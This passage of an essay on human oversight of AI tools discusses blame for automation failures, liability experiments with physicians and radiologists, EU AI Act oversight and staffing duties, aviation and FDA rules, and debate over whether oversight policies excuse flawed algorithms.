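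Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. In emergency medicine, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only 5 of 18 studies reported using a formal framework to plan the introduction of AI. Studies that involved frontline staff in design and deployment reported smoother integration and higher trust, although higher trust does not mean staff caught more errors.

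### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this pattern, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

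One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. The crew made serious mistakes, but the aircraft's computers had detected the inconsistent speeds without alerting the pilots. Attributing the crash only to "pilot error" leaves that design unchanged. Because Elish works from case studies, her argument explains how blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens. It also doesn't imply that operators are never at fault.

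Experiments on legal judgments suggest that doctors who override an AI may put themselves at legal risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave physicians no similar protection. A doctor worried about being sued therefore has a reason to accept an AI's recommendation of standard care even when she doubts that it suits her patient.

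How a radiologist uses AI can also affect whether jurors fault her. In a 2026 experiment, 282 people acted as jurors in a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had worked with an AI system. Nearly 75% found that she had breached her duty of care when she had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. If the groups were of similar size, chance is unlikely to explain the gap of about 22 points. However, the participants only read about the case, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

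The employer usually decides how many times a radiologist reads each scan. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, a hospital saved 67 hours by having radiologists only check the AI's answers instead of reading every X-ray first, but this may leave them more exposed to blame. A second reading does not necessarily prevent errors, since judging first did not protect participants in the heart-sound experiment. Jurors may therefore give radiologists credit for a step that looks careful but has little effect on accuracy.

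Courts can hold a hospital liable for its employees' negligence, and sometimes for its own failures in training or supervision. But a doctor who faces a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing cannot be sure that the hospital will share the blame.

Responsibility for harm can be divided according to who could have prevented it. The American Medical Association's 2026 framework for AI agents in health care assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). By that standard, a nurse who had one minute to check an output would carry less responsibility than the manager who set the schedule. The framework does not bind hospitals or courts, but a hospital can apply the same principle in its disciplinary rules. For example, it can promise not to punish staff for overriding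 the AI when that was reasonable on the information available, even if the AI turns out to have been right.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from *deployers*, the organisations that use them. An employer is normally a deployer. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

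| Article | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4: AI literacy | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14: Human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I |
| 26: Use and staffing | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates as Article 14 |

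Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, decisions on public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I covers products with their own safety laws, including medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, lists delays of 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I products.

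Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider their staff's knowledge and the setting in which they use the system. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

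The change makes the duty easier to meet and harder to test. A hospital could offer a general course on AI's risks and argue that it had complied, even if its nurses still didn't know which patients the ward alarm misses. The Act's definition of AI literacy covers skills, knowledge and awareness of possible harm, but it does not mention knowing which cases the system that staff use gets wrong.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. These abilities closely match the premises of the argument for human-AI teams. But awareness of automation bias is a modest standard.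 In the trial with planted ChatGPT errors, physicians did worse when the errors were present, even though they had received 20 hours of training on AI.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The second person may catch an error the first missed, though both can make the same mistake.

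Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The wording is the same in the July 2026 consolidated text, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. Before introducing a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

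This is the closest the Act comes to addressing the staffing problem, but it sets no minimum review time or number of reviewers and leaves employers free to organise their own resources for oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart, which companies often offer as proof that they have assigned oversight, is not enough. A staffing calculation like the one above would be better evidence, together with records of actual review times and of what happened after overrides.

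By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws that protect people equally well can replace some of the AI Act's requirements. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could narrow the design duties in Article 14 for a medical device, but not the hospital's staffing duties in Article 26. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly to products such as cars, whose safety laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. Member states may pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, so a country could add a minimum review time.

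### Aviation and medical devices

European and US aviation regulators describe the relationship between people and AI differently. Guidance published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2024 separates AI that assists a person (Level 1) from human-AI teaming (Level 2), which has two forms. In *cooperation*, the AI carries out a predefined task to help the person reach their goal. In *collaboration*, the person and the AI work towards a shared goal and have to share their understanding of the situation. Developers have to show more about communication, explanations and the handover of control as the AI decides more. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications.

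The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) advises against treating AI as a person, partly because doing so can make it unclear who is responsible. This advice resembles Shneiderman's objection to the word "team". A developer can still test whether pilots and software coordinate well, while stating clearly in its documents that only people and organisations carry responsibility.

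In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical-device regulation. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasoned that someone making an urgent decision may not have time for this review. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, but the independent-review requirement still applies because it is in the statute.

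Under the condition, a display that makes checking possible counts as a safeguard, whether or not anybody uses it. A doctor could have access to every source behind a recommendation but only one minute to read them. The FDA regulates products, not medical practice, so it cannot tell a hospital how many doctors to put on a shift.

For software that does count as a device, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles in 2021. One tells developers to focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model, and another calls for monitoring after deployment. These principles are sound but not binding, and the evidence behind many devices is thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of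 the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, particularly any that did not name the device, but only a large number of missed trials would change the overall finding.

Pilots need regular training and checks to keep flying, so a regulator that finds a problem with a cockpit system can require every crew to practise for it. Hospitals lack this advantage, and a doctor may start using a new AI tool after a short introduction. A hospital could copy part of the aviation model by letting staff use a high-risk tool only if they regularly pass a test that includes some of the tool's wrong outputs.

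### Can a duty of oversight excuse a bad system?

Ben Green argues that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

The second problem begins when critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair. The agency replies that the algorithm only advises and that an official makes the final decision. This reassures the public, and the agency adopts the system without fixing the fault. The policy therefore includes Elish's crumple zone from the start, because the agency and the vendor can blame the official for not catching the error if someone later comes to harm.

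In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged a judge's use of a commercial risk score whose workings the company kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided that they received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. The court relied on judges to make up for those limits, but no court can be sure that a warning enables them to do so. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

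Green proposes that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show by experiment that the planned form of oversight works. Joint Activity Testing, which compares how staff perform when the AI does well and when it does badly, could provide some of that evidence. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and approve or reject the system.

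Some researchers reply that oversight can work if an organisation creates the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) says that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. The call workers who gave less weight to faulty child-welfare scores show that staff can sometimes oversee a system effectively. An agency would still have to show that its own staff meet these conditions, so this reply is consistent with Green's demand for evidence.

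Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He proposes checking them as democracies check officials, with measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and duties to give reasons. This answers part of Green's first criticism, since the system no longer depends on one attentive person. But these measures cost more, and a second group of reviewers with no more time or information than the first can fail for the same reasons.

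A more serious problem for Green is that rejecting an algorithm leaves existing human errors in place. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 20 of every 100 valid claims on their own and 15 with an algorithm's advice, although they catch almost none of the algorithm's mistakes. Their oversight has failed, but blocking the system until oversight works would mean wrongly refusing five more of every 100 valid claims. Green's first stage could allow for this if the agency were permitted to justify the system by its measured results. The agency would then have to admit that the officials are not a safeguard and provide another, such as a quick appeal to someone who can examine the claim afresh.
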